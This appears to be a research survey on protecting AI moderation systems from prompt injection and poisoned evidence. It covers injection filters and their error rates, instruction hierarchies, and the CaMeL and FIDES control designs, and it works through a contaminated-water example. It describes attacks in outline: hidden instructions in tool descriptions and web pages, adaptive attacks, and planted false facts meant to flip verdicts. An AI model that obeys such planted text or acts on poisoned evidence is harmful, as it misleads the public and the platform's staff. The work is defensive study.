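Both results come from simulations. Selvam and colleagues tested only the core model, without X's other safeguards. Some of them work on Community Notes. As part of the project, X added a defence that recalculates each score using only ratings that X had requested from contributors. If the new score differs too much from the original, the note doesn't appear. This makes manipulation harder because an attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask.

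#### Notes written by AI

AI programs have been able to propose notes since September 2025, but only people can rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended this division of labour. By June 2026, the Community Writer was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that became public. When another writer also proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time.

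The best independent comparison is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), a three-month field test. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI notes more favourably on average. 13.07% of the AI notes became public, compared with 18.02% of the human ones, but the AI notes usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

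Li and Bakker measured helpfulness, not accuracy, and raters can like a confident, well-written note even when it is wrong. The Community Writer's developers also trained one of its models on what raters had previously found helpful. That model's prompt includes the X posts that users most often suggest as sources, so organised users can influence its context. Human raters are then the main safeguard, but they may rely on the same misleading source when they judge the note.

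Community Notes also can't confirm that a post is true. Contributors may write a note saying a post is not misleading, but *Fact-check?* (2026) explains that such notes can't receive the "helpful" status needed to appear. So a true warning about the town's water and a false one that nobody has checked would look the same, with no note under either. Even a correct note on the false warning would effectively need about ten ratings to appear, including some from people with opposing views, and a post about a small town may never attract that many. An AI moderator can use a published note as evidence against a post, but it should draw no conclusion from a missing one.

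## Filtering: detecting and removing suspicious context

Many filters need only the text itself, whereas source checks and corroboration need outside information, such as a list of approved websites or a second report. A platform can add such a filter without changing its moderator model or asking its suppliers to do anything. But every filter misses some attacks and stops some harmless text, and on most platforms harmless text is far more common than attacks.

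### Four kinds of filter

Pattern rules check text for particular words or forms. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for injection filters, describes a simple set of rules covering phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions, attempts to extract those instructions, invitations to play a role, and signs of encoding. A single match is enough to flag a text. Rules run quickly, and staff can see which one flagged a text, but an attacker may be able to avoid them by rewording.

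A trained classifier is a small model that gives each text a score, and the platform acts on texts that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

A model judge is a second language model that reads the text and answers a question about it, such as whether the text contains instructions for an AI system. A judge can apply a written policy, but it needs more computing power than a small classifier, and the attacker's text enters its context too.

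Normalisation converts text to a standard form that other filters can process, for example by deleting invisible characters or decoding encoded passages. It can also damage legitimate text. Standard Persian spelling uses an invisible character inside common words, as *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) points out, and Thai and Khmer can use another to mark word breaks. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans up the text of scanned books, makes its drastic changes only in an internal copy for comparing passages, which it never stores or shows to readers. A moderation system can likewise run its filters on a normalised copy and keep the original intact.

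A platform can place these filters at three points:

| Position | What the filter reads | Suitable filters | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool list | Tool descriptions | Normalisation and pattern rules, followed by staff review | A tool is unavailable until someone approves it |
| Before retrieved text enters the context | Web pages, search results, past cases | Normalisation, then a trained classifier or a judge | The moderator model loses evidence |
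| Before the verdict takes effect | The evidence together with the model's answer | A judge, or a check that the evidence supports the answer | A person reviews a sound verdict |

### A scanner for tool descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a scanner that checks tool descriptions for instruction patterns (such as a command followed by a tool's name or a web address), encoded content and lengths over 500 characters. They ran it on the descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers.

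| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 6 of 125 (4.8%) |
| Encoded content | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 (0.8%) |
| Length | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 3 of 125 (2.4%) |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

All the rejections came from the instruction check. The encoding check found nothing because the attacks used a kind of encoding it doesn't look for. In the 25 scenarios that passed, the instruction was outside the description, or the rules didn't catch its wording or form. For example, some instructions read like statements of policy and others were in a foreign language.

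The scanner missed instructions in invisible characters, which never worked on any model in the main experiment, but it also missed foreign-language instructions, which were among the most successful. Rejecting 44% of the scenarios therefore doesn't mean preventing 44% of successful attacks.

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mention another tool for a good reason, such as telling the model when to use the other tool instead. False alarms in tool descriptions matter little because a platform with 40 tools could expect about three, and staff could settle them in an afternoon. Retrieved text is harder to screen because it changes with every post.

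### Trained detectors on retrieved text

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen trained detectors and two model judges on the outputs of AI agents' tools. The outputs came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two sets of simulated tasks such as banking and customer service. Liu also used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. None of the tasks involved moderation.

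At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged from none to over 90% of the harmless tool outputs. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Because one task can need several outputs, those flags would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

To compare detection fairly, Liu then set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless items. The table shows the share of attacks that four of the detectors and one of the judges caught.

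| Filter | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 as a judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A platform that chose its filter by the BIPIA results would pick PIGuard, which missed nearly every attack in AgentDojo. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA texts, so it had already learned that format. Training on the attacks themselves helped much less. PIGuard's training data also included most of the instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of these instructions and 55.8% of those that weren't in its training data.

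The format of harmless text also affects how often detectors flag it. Removing the field labels from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks. A moderation platform would therefore learn little from a published score. It needs to test a detector on its own search results, past cases and posts, in the format the detector will receive.

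Published filters have weakened against attackers who adapt to them, so Liu treats all these detection rates as upper limits.

Simple filters can work better than more elaborate ones. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) compares three ways of cleaning retrieved passages that contain planted instructions. Without a filter, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B followed 92.4% of the instructions. Keyword rules lowered this to 15.2% and a trained classifier to 22.4%. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove instructions, lowered it only to 80.3%. The classifier also deleted 7% of the text, including harmless technical passages. The keyword rules may have done well because much of the planted text used wording on their list. The rules did worse when an instruction was spread over several lines.

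### What a model judge depends on

A judge's results can depend heavily on how its prompt is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests four wordings. The least sensitive caught 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless texts. The most sensitive, which told the judge to act as a security analyst, caught 93% but flagged 18.9% of harmless texts. It also flagged 91.1% of one set of harmless emails.

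The wording of a judge's prompt matters for moderation. Liu's judges were asked whether a text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The judge built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 caught 61% to 69% of BIPIA's attacks involving code, but only 1% of those that altered how the assistant answered the user's own question. Attacks on a moderator are usually of the second kind, because the platform has asked for a verdict and the attacker wants to change it. A moderation judge should therefore be asked directly whether the text tries to influence the verdict.

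#### Injections among citizens' opinions

The test whose inputs most resemble social media posts comes from research on digital democracy. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied language models that read several people's opinions on a policy question and write a consensus statement for the group. The opinions came from a 2023 experiment in the UK. In each attacked group, Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion with an instruction telling the model, for example, to support one side or declare agreement impossible.

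Three filters then examined each text separately:

- The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model received a policy that defined prompt injection. The policy also said what to leave alone, including commands, emotional language and strong political views that didn't try to steer the AI system.
- Qwen3Guard, a safety model from Alibaba, used its built-in category for attempts to bypass a model's rules.
- A grammar program without a language model flagged any text that contained more than one command.

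The gpt-oss-safeguard model flagged 99.31% of the injections and none of the genuine opinions, outperforming the other two. This is encouraging for moderation because political opinions contain many demands that resemble commands. But all the injections came from one set of 40 hand-written texts, and the participants were volunteers discussing policy, not abusive users.

This nearly perfect filter only partly protected the final result. Without it, 57.9% of consensus statements from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B moved away from the majority's position. When the system replaced every flagged text with the words "Opinion Deleted", the figure fell only to 47.7%. The filter missed fewer than 1% of injections, so most of the remaining errors must have another cause. Gudiño-Rosero notes that such models are bad at counting opinions. Summarising the opinions in a fixed format and training the model to tally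 them before writing reduced the errors to 20.2%. A platform that measures only how many attacks its filter catches could therefore overestimate how much its verdicts have improved.

### False statements that look normal

The filters so far look for instructions, which a false statement doesn't need. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built an "evaluation agent" that looks for both. It examines retrieved passages for five warning signs: suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within a passage, contradictions between passages, and a passage whose meaning is far from that of the rest. After the main model has answered, the agent also checks whether the passages support the answer. It combines the results into a trust score:

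T = 0.40 × F + 0.35 × C + 0.25 × (1 − P)

F measures how well the passages support the answer, C measures how consistent the passages are with one another, and P measures how likely they are to be poisoned. All three range from 0 to 1, and the agent treats any answer with a score below 0.5 as unreliable.

On its own, this formula gives too little weight to poisoning, because even a P of 1 can lower the score by only 0.25. Giri and colleagues therefore reduce the whole score further, by up to 40%, when P is above 0.70. In their example, a case with a P of 0.9 initially scores 0.59, which would pass. The extra reduction multiplies this by 0.733, giving 0.43, so the agent rejects the answer.

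The agent was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with four ways of altering the source passages. Each test had 85 clean cases and 15 poisoned ones.

| Change to the passage | Poisoned cases caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an instruction | 15 of 15 | 96.8% |
| Adding a contradictory statement | 8 of 15 | 66.7% |
| Adding misleading qualifications | 3 of 15 | 33.3% |
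| Swapping a name or number | 0 of 15 | 0% |

The agent caught every added instruction, with one false alarm, and missed every swapped name or number. Each test had only 15 poisoned cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

Giri and colleagues call this limit intrinsic to detection based on the surface of a text. If someone changes the bacteria count in a laboratory report from 0 to 40, the grammar, tone and format stay the same, so adjusting the threshold or the weights can't reveal the change. The agent would need the real count to detect it.

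The argument is convincing when the altered passage is the only one on the subject, but a filter can detect a conflict when other passages give the true figure. In a second experiment, on 40 rules for writing secure software, the agent caught 58.3% of the swaps because some changes made the rules inconsistent with one another. But only 29.2% of its alarms were correct, and it caught none of the added contradictions or misleading qualifications. Small factual edits therefore need to be caught mainly by checking where a passage came from and whether other sources support it.

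The agent also performed poorly on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, a task closer to a moderator's work. It was right 73% of the time, while trusting everything would have been right 85%. Each check took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is too slow to run on every post on a large platform.

### One million items

The number of false alarms a filter raises depends on how much harmless text it screens. Suppose a platform screens one million items, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are poisoned and 999,000 are harmless. The first column of results below uses the rates of Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner, and the second uses Horizon-Labs' result on AgentDojo.

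| | Scanner (44.4% caught, 7.2% false alarms) | Horizon-Labs (82.2% caught, 1% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned items caught | 444 | 822 |
| Poisoned items missed | 556 | 178 |
| Harmless items flagged | 71,928 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.6% | 7.6% |

At the scanner's rates, the platform would catch roughly 440 poisoned items and raise about 72,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 163 would be correct. Reviewing each alarm for one minute would take about 1,200 hours. After a hundred false alarms in a row, a reviewer might well stop looking carefully.

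These rates are only illustrative for moderation. Shaikh and Montaruli measured them on tool descriptions, which differ from posts and news articles in length, style and purpose. The 44.4% is also a share of attack scenarios that researchers selected, not of the attacks a platform would receive. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the real share could be much lower.

In this calculation, a filter that catches 44.4% of the poisoned items could flag only 444 of the 999,000 harmless ones, or about one in 2,250, if half of its alarms are to be correct. A test on 125 harmless texts can't confirm a false alarm rate that low, even if the filter flags none of them. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs at its default threshold, but a filter with a true rate of nearly 1% could still produce that result by luck. A platform needs to test its filter on many thousands of ordinary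 items before relying on it.

A moderation system can also use filters in sequence, with quick rules selecting items for a slower judge. In this example, the judge would read about 72,000 items instead of a million. This second check reduces false alarms but can't recover the 556 poisoned items that the rules missed.

### When the evidence resembles an attack

In most applications, a filter can discard a document containing instructions for an AI system with little loss to the user. An AI moderator can't discard such material as easily, because the suspicious text may be what it has to judge.

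Suppose a resident finds a fake website for the town's water utility, with a hidden instruction telling AI systems to treat its notices as genuine. The resident posts a warning that quotes the instruction. A filter that detects the quoted instruction may delete it, so the moderator model receives the accusation without the evidence for it.

Shire and Kim measured this kind of mistake with harmless texts about computer security, many of which discuss prompt injection. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data wrongly flagged about a third of the texts taken from public sources. None of the three detectors they trained had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging no more than 10% of these texts.

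Adding similar harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on texts the researchers wrote themselves, but not on the public ones. These texts were chosen to be difficult, so the false alarm rate doesn't apply to ordinary posts. But false alarms may be a problem on forums where people discuss scams, security or AI.

Some filters seem better than others at handling suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on harmless prompts containing words common in injections. The Granite model flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none.

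Moderation models have long had difficulty distinguishing abuse and falsehoods from text that mentions them in order to object. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 misclassified 8.9% of replies opposing hate speech as hateful and 10.2% of replies correcting misinformation as misinformation. Its error rate was 4.5% when it recognised that the language was only a mention and 15.8% when it didn't. The model is now old, but explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors, and a platform can try the same with a judge that looks for injections.

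Useful evidence can also consist of instructions. The most important line in a genuine emergency notice may be the one telling residents to boil their water. *PISanitizer* (2025), which removes instructions from long documents, can't tell harmless ones from malicious ones. In a test on AI agents' tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 48% to 3%, but it also lowered the agents' performance score from 0.82 to 0.71 when there was no attack. Of 13 examined cases in which the filter had affected performance, 11 contained harmless instructions that the task required.

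### Removing, masking and flagging

A platform has three main ways to respond when a filter finds something suspicious:

| Response | What the moderator model reads | Advantage | Risk in moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing | The item without the suspicious text | The removed instruction can't influence the model | The model doesn't know anything is missing |
| Masking | The item with a placeholder in the gap | The masked instruction can't influence the model, which can see that something is missing | The model can't judge the masked words |
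| Flagging | The whole item, unless the system first sends it to a person | The evidence stays intact | A planted instruction can still influence the model |

Removal is especially risky for short posts. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes a filter that deletes suspicious sentences. If every sentence is suspicious, it keeps the least suspicious one so that the model still receives some text. This suits a long document with one planted instruction, but if the filter mistook every sentence of a threatening post for an instruction, the model would receive only the mildest one and might allow the post.

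Masking only the suspicious text preserves more context than discarding the whole result. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for AI agents, uses rules to replace suspicious text with a placeholder, and indexes the original tool results before changing anything. But when a passage addresses the agent directly, the rules remove everything from there to the end of that result. A search result could therefore lose the utility's test figures if they came after a planted sentence of this kind.

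A filter can detect suspicious text without deleting it. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) presents a filter that checks every input but removes text only if the developer turns that function on. A moderation platform can use a separate setting for each kind of context. It can block a suspicious tool description, because the description is not evidence about any post. Masking the suspicious part of a retrieved page is a reasonable default, as long as the system keeps the original and looks for another source when the masked part might matter.

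The safest choice for the post itself is to flag it and have a person read the original. The attempt to manipulate the moderator may also be useful evidence. The scam page with 24 hidden messages to an AI ad reviewer would have looked more innocent if those messages had been removed. But the flag shouldn't count as proof that a post breaks the rules, since the author may be quoting someone else's attack.

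A platform with too many flagged posts for its staff to review could have the model judge each one twice, once in full and once with the suspicious part masked, and send it to a person if the verdicts differ. This would catch a planted instruction that turns "remove" into "allow" when the rest of the post is clearly abusive. It would fail if the masked part also contained the abuse, since the full version might pass because of the instruction and the masked version because nothing abusive remained. The system should therefore never clear a post automatically when the filter has masked a substantial part of it.

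## Limiting what untrusted context can change

Every filter misses some planted text, so a platform also needs a defence that works when nobody has noticed the attack. It can restrict what outside text can affect, whether or not the text is malicious. Weaker restrictions instruct the model to treat outside text differently, while stronger ones use ordinary software around the model to block certain actions even if the model is misled.

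### Marking text and ranking instructions

The simplest restriction is to show the model where outside text begins and ends. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes two ways to do this. Delimiting places special symbols before and after a document and tells the model what they mean. Datamarking repeats a symbol throughout the document, which marks every passage as outside text.

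*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts markers every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The markers roughly double the number of tokens in the marked text. This increase matters little for an assistant whose context is mostly trusted, but an AI moderator would have to mark the post and every retrieved page.

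Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives a common order, with the developer's system prompt first, then the user, the conversation history and tool results. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) allows any number of levels, even within one message, so a platform could rank its own policy above a partner's guidance.

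Ranking instructions by authority settles conflicts between them, but an attacker can write an instruction that doesn't openly conflict with any other. In the five-level scheme of *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the model should follow both instructions when they are compatible. An instruction on a web page to treat the page as verified, for example, doesn't contradict a policy against false emergency claims. An AI moderator needs a stricter rule that it never follows instructions found in posts or search results.

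Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that leading models also often break the ranking of instructions. By adjusting a model's internal values while it runs, they raised the share of cases in which it followed the higher-ranked instruction from under 18% to as much as 92% on controlled tests. An attacker who can try again could still exploit the remaining failures.

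*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers who adapted to delimiting succeeded more than 95% of the time. It also cites results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, on coding tasks, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. Someone who can post a hundred variations of the same message has a similar number of attempts.

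### How trust labels travel

Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, limits what untrusted context can change without relying on the model to resist it. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, software labels each piece of data, carries the labels over to anything derived from it, and checks them before each tool call.

In the simplest scheme, data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and combining the two gives untrusted data:

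T ⊔ U = U

If a model summarises the platform's policy together with an anonymous web page, the software labels the summary untrusted. It can't determine which parts of the input shaped the summary, so it treats all of them as having done so. A second label records who may read the data. If Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both. The software keeps the labels outside the model's context, so text in that context can't change them.

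### CaMeL: planning before reading

Researchers at Google DeepMind presented CaMeL in 2025. It separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
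3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and returns only the requested value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the inputs and their tags against security rules, then allows or blocks the call.

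A planted instruction that reaches the quarantined model can't add a step to the plan, but it can change the value the model returns, for example by replacing the real address with the attacker's. The tags help here because a rule can forbid sending anything to an address tagged as coming from an untrusted source.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the simulated tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used almost three times as many tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much slower than simple filters or prompts. CaMeL also makes more work for developers, because the plan has to process each tool's output before any model has seen it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore had to add a full description of the output format to every tool.

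### FIDES: hiding text until the agent needs it

CaMeL fixes its plan before the system reads anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers that instead lets the agent plan one step at a time.

When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, query an isolated model about its contents, or open it. Opening it makes the planning model's context untrusted from then on, so the rules block consequential actions such as sending money.

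FIDES can also limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The label records this limit. A rule may then let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text influence an action, since a single bit can't carry a planted instruction.

If the labels and rules are right, untrusted text can't make the agent take an action that the rules reserve for trusted contexts. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the isolated model can still give a wrong answer, such as when an email makes it return an empty summary. They also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES would not stop the poisoned translation tool in the earlier water-supply example.

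They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last column averages AgentDojo's four groups of tasks equally, with no attack under way.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 84% |
| Rules without hidden variables | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES without rules | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 50% |

The rules stopped the attacks, and hiding text let the agent complete some tasks that the rules would otherwise have blocked. Many of the remaining failures were intended, such as those on several banking tasks that require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A stronger model, o1, completed more tasks, but both models are now old, so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest.

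In reporting these zeros, Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking data. This matters for moderation because, if the text is a verdict, changing it may be all the attacker wants.

### Successors and early deployments

Work in 2026 has concentrated on letting agents do more under these restrictions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built PRUDENTIA, which extends FIDES by telling the planning model which rules apply so that it can avoid breaking them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

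CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the whole plan before running it. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer. A moderation platform could similarly reject any plan that removes an emergency warning without first consulting the health authority.

There is still little evidence on how these designs perform against attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues tested one, Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. It cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to deceive it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But it also reduced task completion under attack from 45% to 27%. They used one small model and one kind of adaptive attack, and their company builds security tools on the same principle.

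Deployment has begun on a small scale, in coding and office assistants rather than in moderation. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature, which it presented in May 2026. Microsoft and GitHub have extended GitHub's MCP server so it can attach trust labels to its results, using a metadata field that MCP already provides. Programs that don't support the labels can ignore them.

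The Agent Framework treats a tool as trusted if developers forget to label it, so one oversight on a moderation platform could let an open web search bypass the rules. GitHub's server labels text from private repositories as trusted. Doing the same for a platform's private library of past cases would be risky, because strangers wrote the posts in it. The platform could trust the recorded verdicts but not the posts.

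Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says developers can do without FIDES when "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". In moderation, a wrong answer becomes a wrong action as soon as software carries out the verdict, so this distinction doesn't hold.

### Why false evidence can still change a verdict

The main argument against relying on these designs in moderation has four premises:

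1. The designs protect actions by preventing untrusted text from choosing them.
2. A verdict such as removal is an action.
3. The correct verdict often depends on facts that the platform can learn only from outside evidence.
4. Some of that evidence may be false, and the platform can't always tell.

To reach correct verdicts, a moderation system must let outside evidence influence its actions. False evidence can therefore lead to a wrong verdict even if the model obeys no planted instruction.

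Narisetty and colleagues note that controlling actions does not stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, and that CaMeL explicitly excludes this problem. They call tasks in which untrusted data must determine an action the deepest open problem in the field.

Moderation always depends on untrusted text because the post itself is untrusted, so a rule that kept such text from influencing any action would forbid all automated verdicts. Hiding the evidence from the model can make it miss relevant information. In one AgentDojo task, an agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious payment. It changed the password because the amount was large, without reading the payment's hidden description, which broke no rule but ignored relevant evidence. Similarly, a moderator that never opened its search results would be safe from poisoned text in them but would learn nothing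 from them.

FIDES offers a possible way around the third premise by letting only a yes-or-no answer through. This works against planted instructions because one bit is too little to describe a new action. But the water-supply verdict depends on one bit, whether the water is contaminated, so a false laboratory report can change the verdict by changing that bit alone.

The argument establishes that false evidence can change a verdict, but not how often it does. Wu, Chang and Yan (2026) measured this on a small scale in *Poisoned into Action*. They tested a model that must choose from a fixed list of actions, such as closing a security incident, leaving it for investigation or escalating it. They ran each of 20 invented tasks about incidents and document releases three times.

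A planted document that gave a false meaning for a code in the records reached the model in all 60 runs and caused 5 wrong actions, each of which left an urgent incident in the ordinary queue. When the researchers added false meanings directly to the case record, 10 of 60 runs went wrong, while explicit commands in the same place caused no errors. This shows that a model that doesn't follow planted commands can still act on false statements. It doesn't establish that false statements generally work better than commands, because neither caused errors in another test that always showed the planted document to the model.

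When the researchers fixed the planted text's position, including the correct reference reduced the number of runs that went wrong from 119 of 120 to 55. The reference also reduced errors from 60 to 0 when the planted text was harmless, so most of its benefit came from informing the model rather than from specifically protecting it against attack.

### What fixed verdicts and unequal rules can do

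Supporters of these designs can reply that a platform can reduce harm without guaranteeing correct verdicts. It can limit the model to a short list of verdicts and require stronger evidence for the more harmful ones.

A moderator that can only allow, label, restrict, remove or refer a post can't send private messages to an attacker, even if the attacker completely deceives it. But it can still choose the wrong one of these actions. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, every wrong action was a permitted choice in the correct format.

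Unequal evidence requirements limit the influence of untrusted context more, provided that the platform also treats leaving a post up as a verdict. A rule that guarded only against unnecessary escalation would have missed all five errors in the incident test, because the attack made an urgent case look routine. Similarly, a strict evidence requirement for removing posts helps anyone who wants a false warning to stay online.

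The reply is therefore a good argument for limiting damage. It is strongest when the platform can give a mild, easily reversed verdict, such as a label, and weakest when both leaving a post up and taking it down could seriously hurt people.

### Rules for the water-supply post

The platform's own software has to enforce such rules, because a misled model can fail to follow rules that exist only in its prompt. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the host application as the last place where developers can programme a check before a tool runs.

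The software also has to keep the sources separate. If the model reads the utility's notice and an anonymous page together, the ordinary labelling rule makes its answer untrusted, so anyone who got a page into the search results could prevent a removal, regardless of the page's content. To avoid this, an isolated model can read one source at a time, as in RobustRAG, and output whether that source describes the water as safe, contaminated or neither. The software then adds the trust label and applies the rules. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) applies the same separation to AI agents that use websites.

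The rules below are an illustration and have not been tested. A source is verified if the platform has checked its identity and accepts it as a source on this subject. Sources count as independent only if each took its own samples.

| Best evidence about today's water | Permitted automatic verdict on the warning |
|---|---|
| User reports only | Leave up with an "unconfirmed" label and keep searching |
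| An unverified page, whatever it reports | The same, and send to a person |
| One verified source reports safe water | Leave up with a label linking to the source |
| Two independent verified sources report safe water | Remove |
| A verified source reports contamination and none disagrees | Leave up without a warning label |
| Verified sources disagree | Leave up with a "disputed" label and send to a person |

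Suppose an attacker publishes a false report of bacteria in safe water. If the utility and the health authority have both found the water safe, the attacker's page can't protect the post from moderation. If neither has reported a finding, the page can get the post sent to a reviewer but can't get its "unconfirmed" label removed.

The rules also prevent a forged notice on an unverified website from removing a true warning. A false notice from the utility would put a misleading label on the post, but to get the post removed, the attacker would also need to corrupt a second verified source.

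This protection can also keep false warnings up longer. In the first version of the example, the platform removed the false warning because of the utility's notice and a fact-check by a newspaper that hadn't tested the water. Under these rules, the platform would label the warning but leave it up until the health authority published its own results. In a town where nobody else tests the water, it might never come down automatically.

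### When a review is what the attacker wants

If a moderation system sends uncertain cases to people, attackers can easily create extra work for them. Suppose reviewers can handle 500 cases a day and normally receive 400. An attacker posts 1,000 false warnings about different towns and publishes an unverified page to support each one. The reviewers can take only 100 extra cases a day, so they would need ten days to clear the backlog.

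An attack that fails to change a verdict can still delay it. Wu and colleagues tested a safeguard that removed each low-trust source in turn, repeated the search and allowed an action only if the model's choice stayed the same. With two planted documents in the collection, the safeguard blocked the one wrong action and 10 of the 59 correct ones. Without any planted documents, it blocked 16 of 60 correct actions, 12 of them because of a design error that the researchers fixed.

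A platform can reduce reviewers' workload by asking for a review only when unverified evidence could affect the outcome. Under the rules above, a reviewer doesn't need to look at an anonymous page once two independent verified sources agree. This helps least in small towns with few verified sources.

Reviewers can also judge sources instead of individual posts. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks, where a person can approve the email once or approve ten separate actions. Similarly, if 1,000 posts rely on 20 pages, reviewers could check the 20 pages. But a mistaken approval would affect every post that relies on that page, so each approval should cover one stated fact and expire quickly.

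The platform also has to decide what to do with a post awaiting review. Hiding it lets attackers suppress a true warning for hours by triggering a review, while leaving it up lets them keep a false warning online by filling the queue. The platform can leave a drinking-water warning up with its "unconfirmed" label, but it should probably hide a post recommending a dangerous home treatment until it is reviewed. Reviewing the most widely viewed posts first would keep a thousand unread warnings from delaying the review of one that is spreading.

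## Records, human review and appeals

Some false evidence will pass every check, so a platform also needs a way to find and correct its wrong verdicts. This depends on what the platform saved when the model judged the post. Web pages and search rankings change, and suppliers update their tools, so staff who have only the post can't work out later what the model read.

### The decision record

Suppose the town's water really is contaminated. An attacker has taken over the utility's website and posted a notice saying that this morning's tests were normal. A resident posts a true warning, and a platform that doesn't require a second source removes it. The platform's record of that verdict might look like this (the details are invented):

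| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Post | Number, full text, posted 10:02, 12 reports |
| Policy | False emergency claims, version 14 |
| Platform's instructions | Version 31 |
| Past cases | Two false flood warnings, with their labels at the time |
| Tool descriptions | News search, version 3, hash 9c41…; translation, version 7, hash e07b… |
| Query | The town's name and "water contamination", 10:04 |
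| Passage 1 | Notice on the utility's website, saved copy, 10:04, hash 5fa2… |
| Passage 2 | Newspaper article quoting the notice, saved copy, 10:04, hash b816… |
| Model | Name, exact version and settings |
| Output | Water is safe; claim is false; remove |
| Action | Software removed the post at 10:05; no reviewer |

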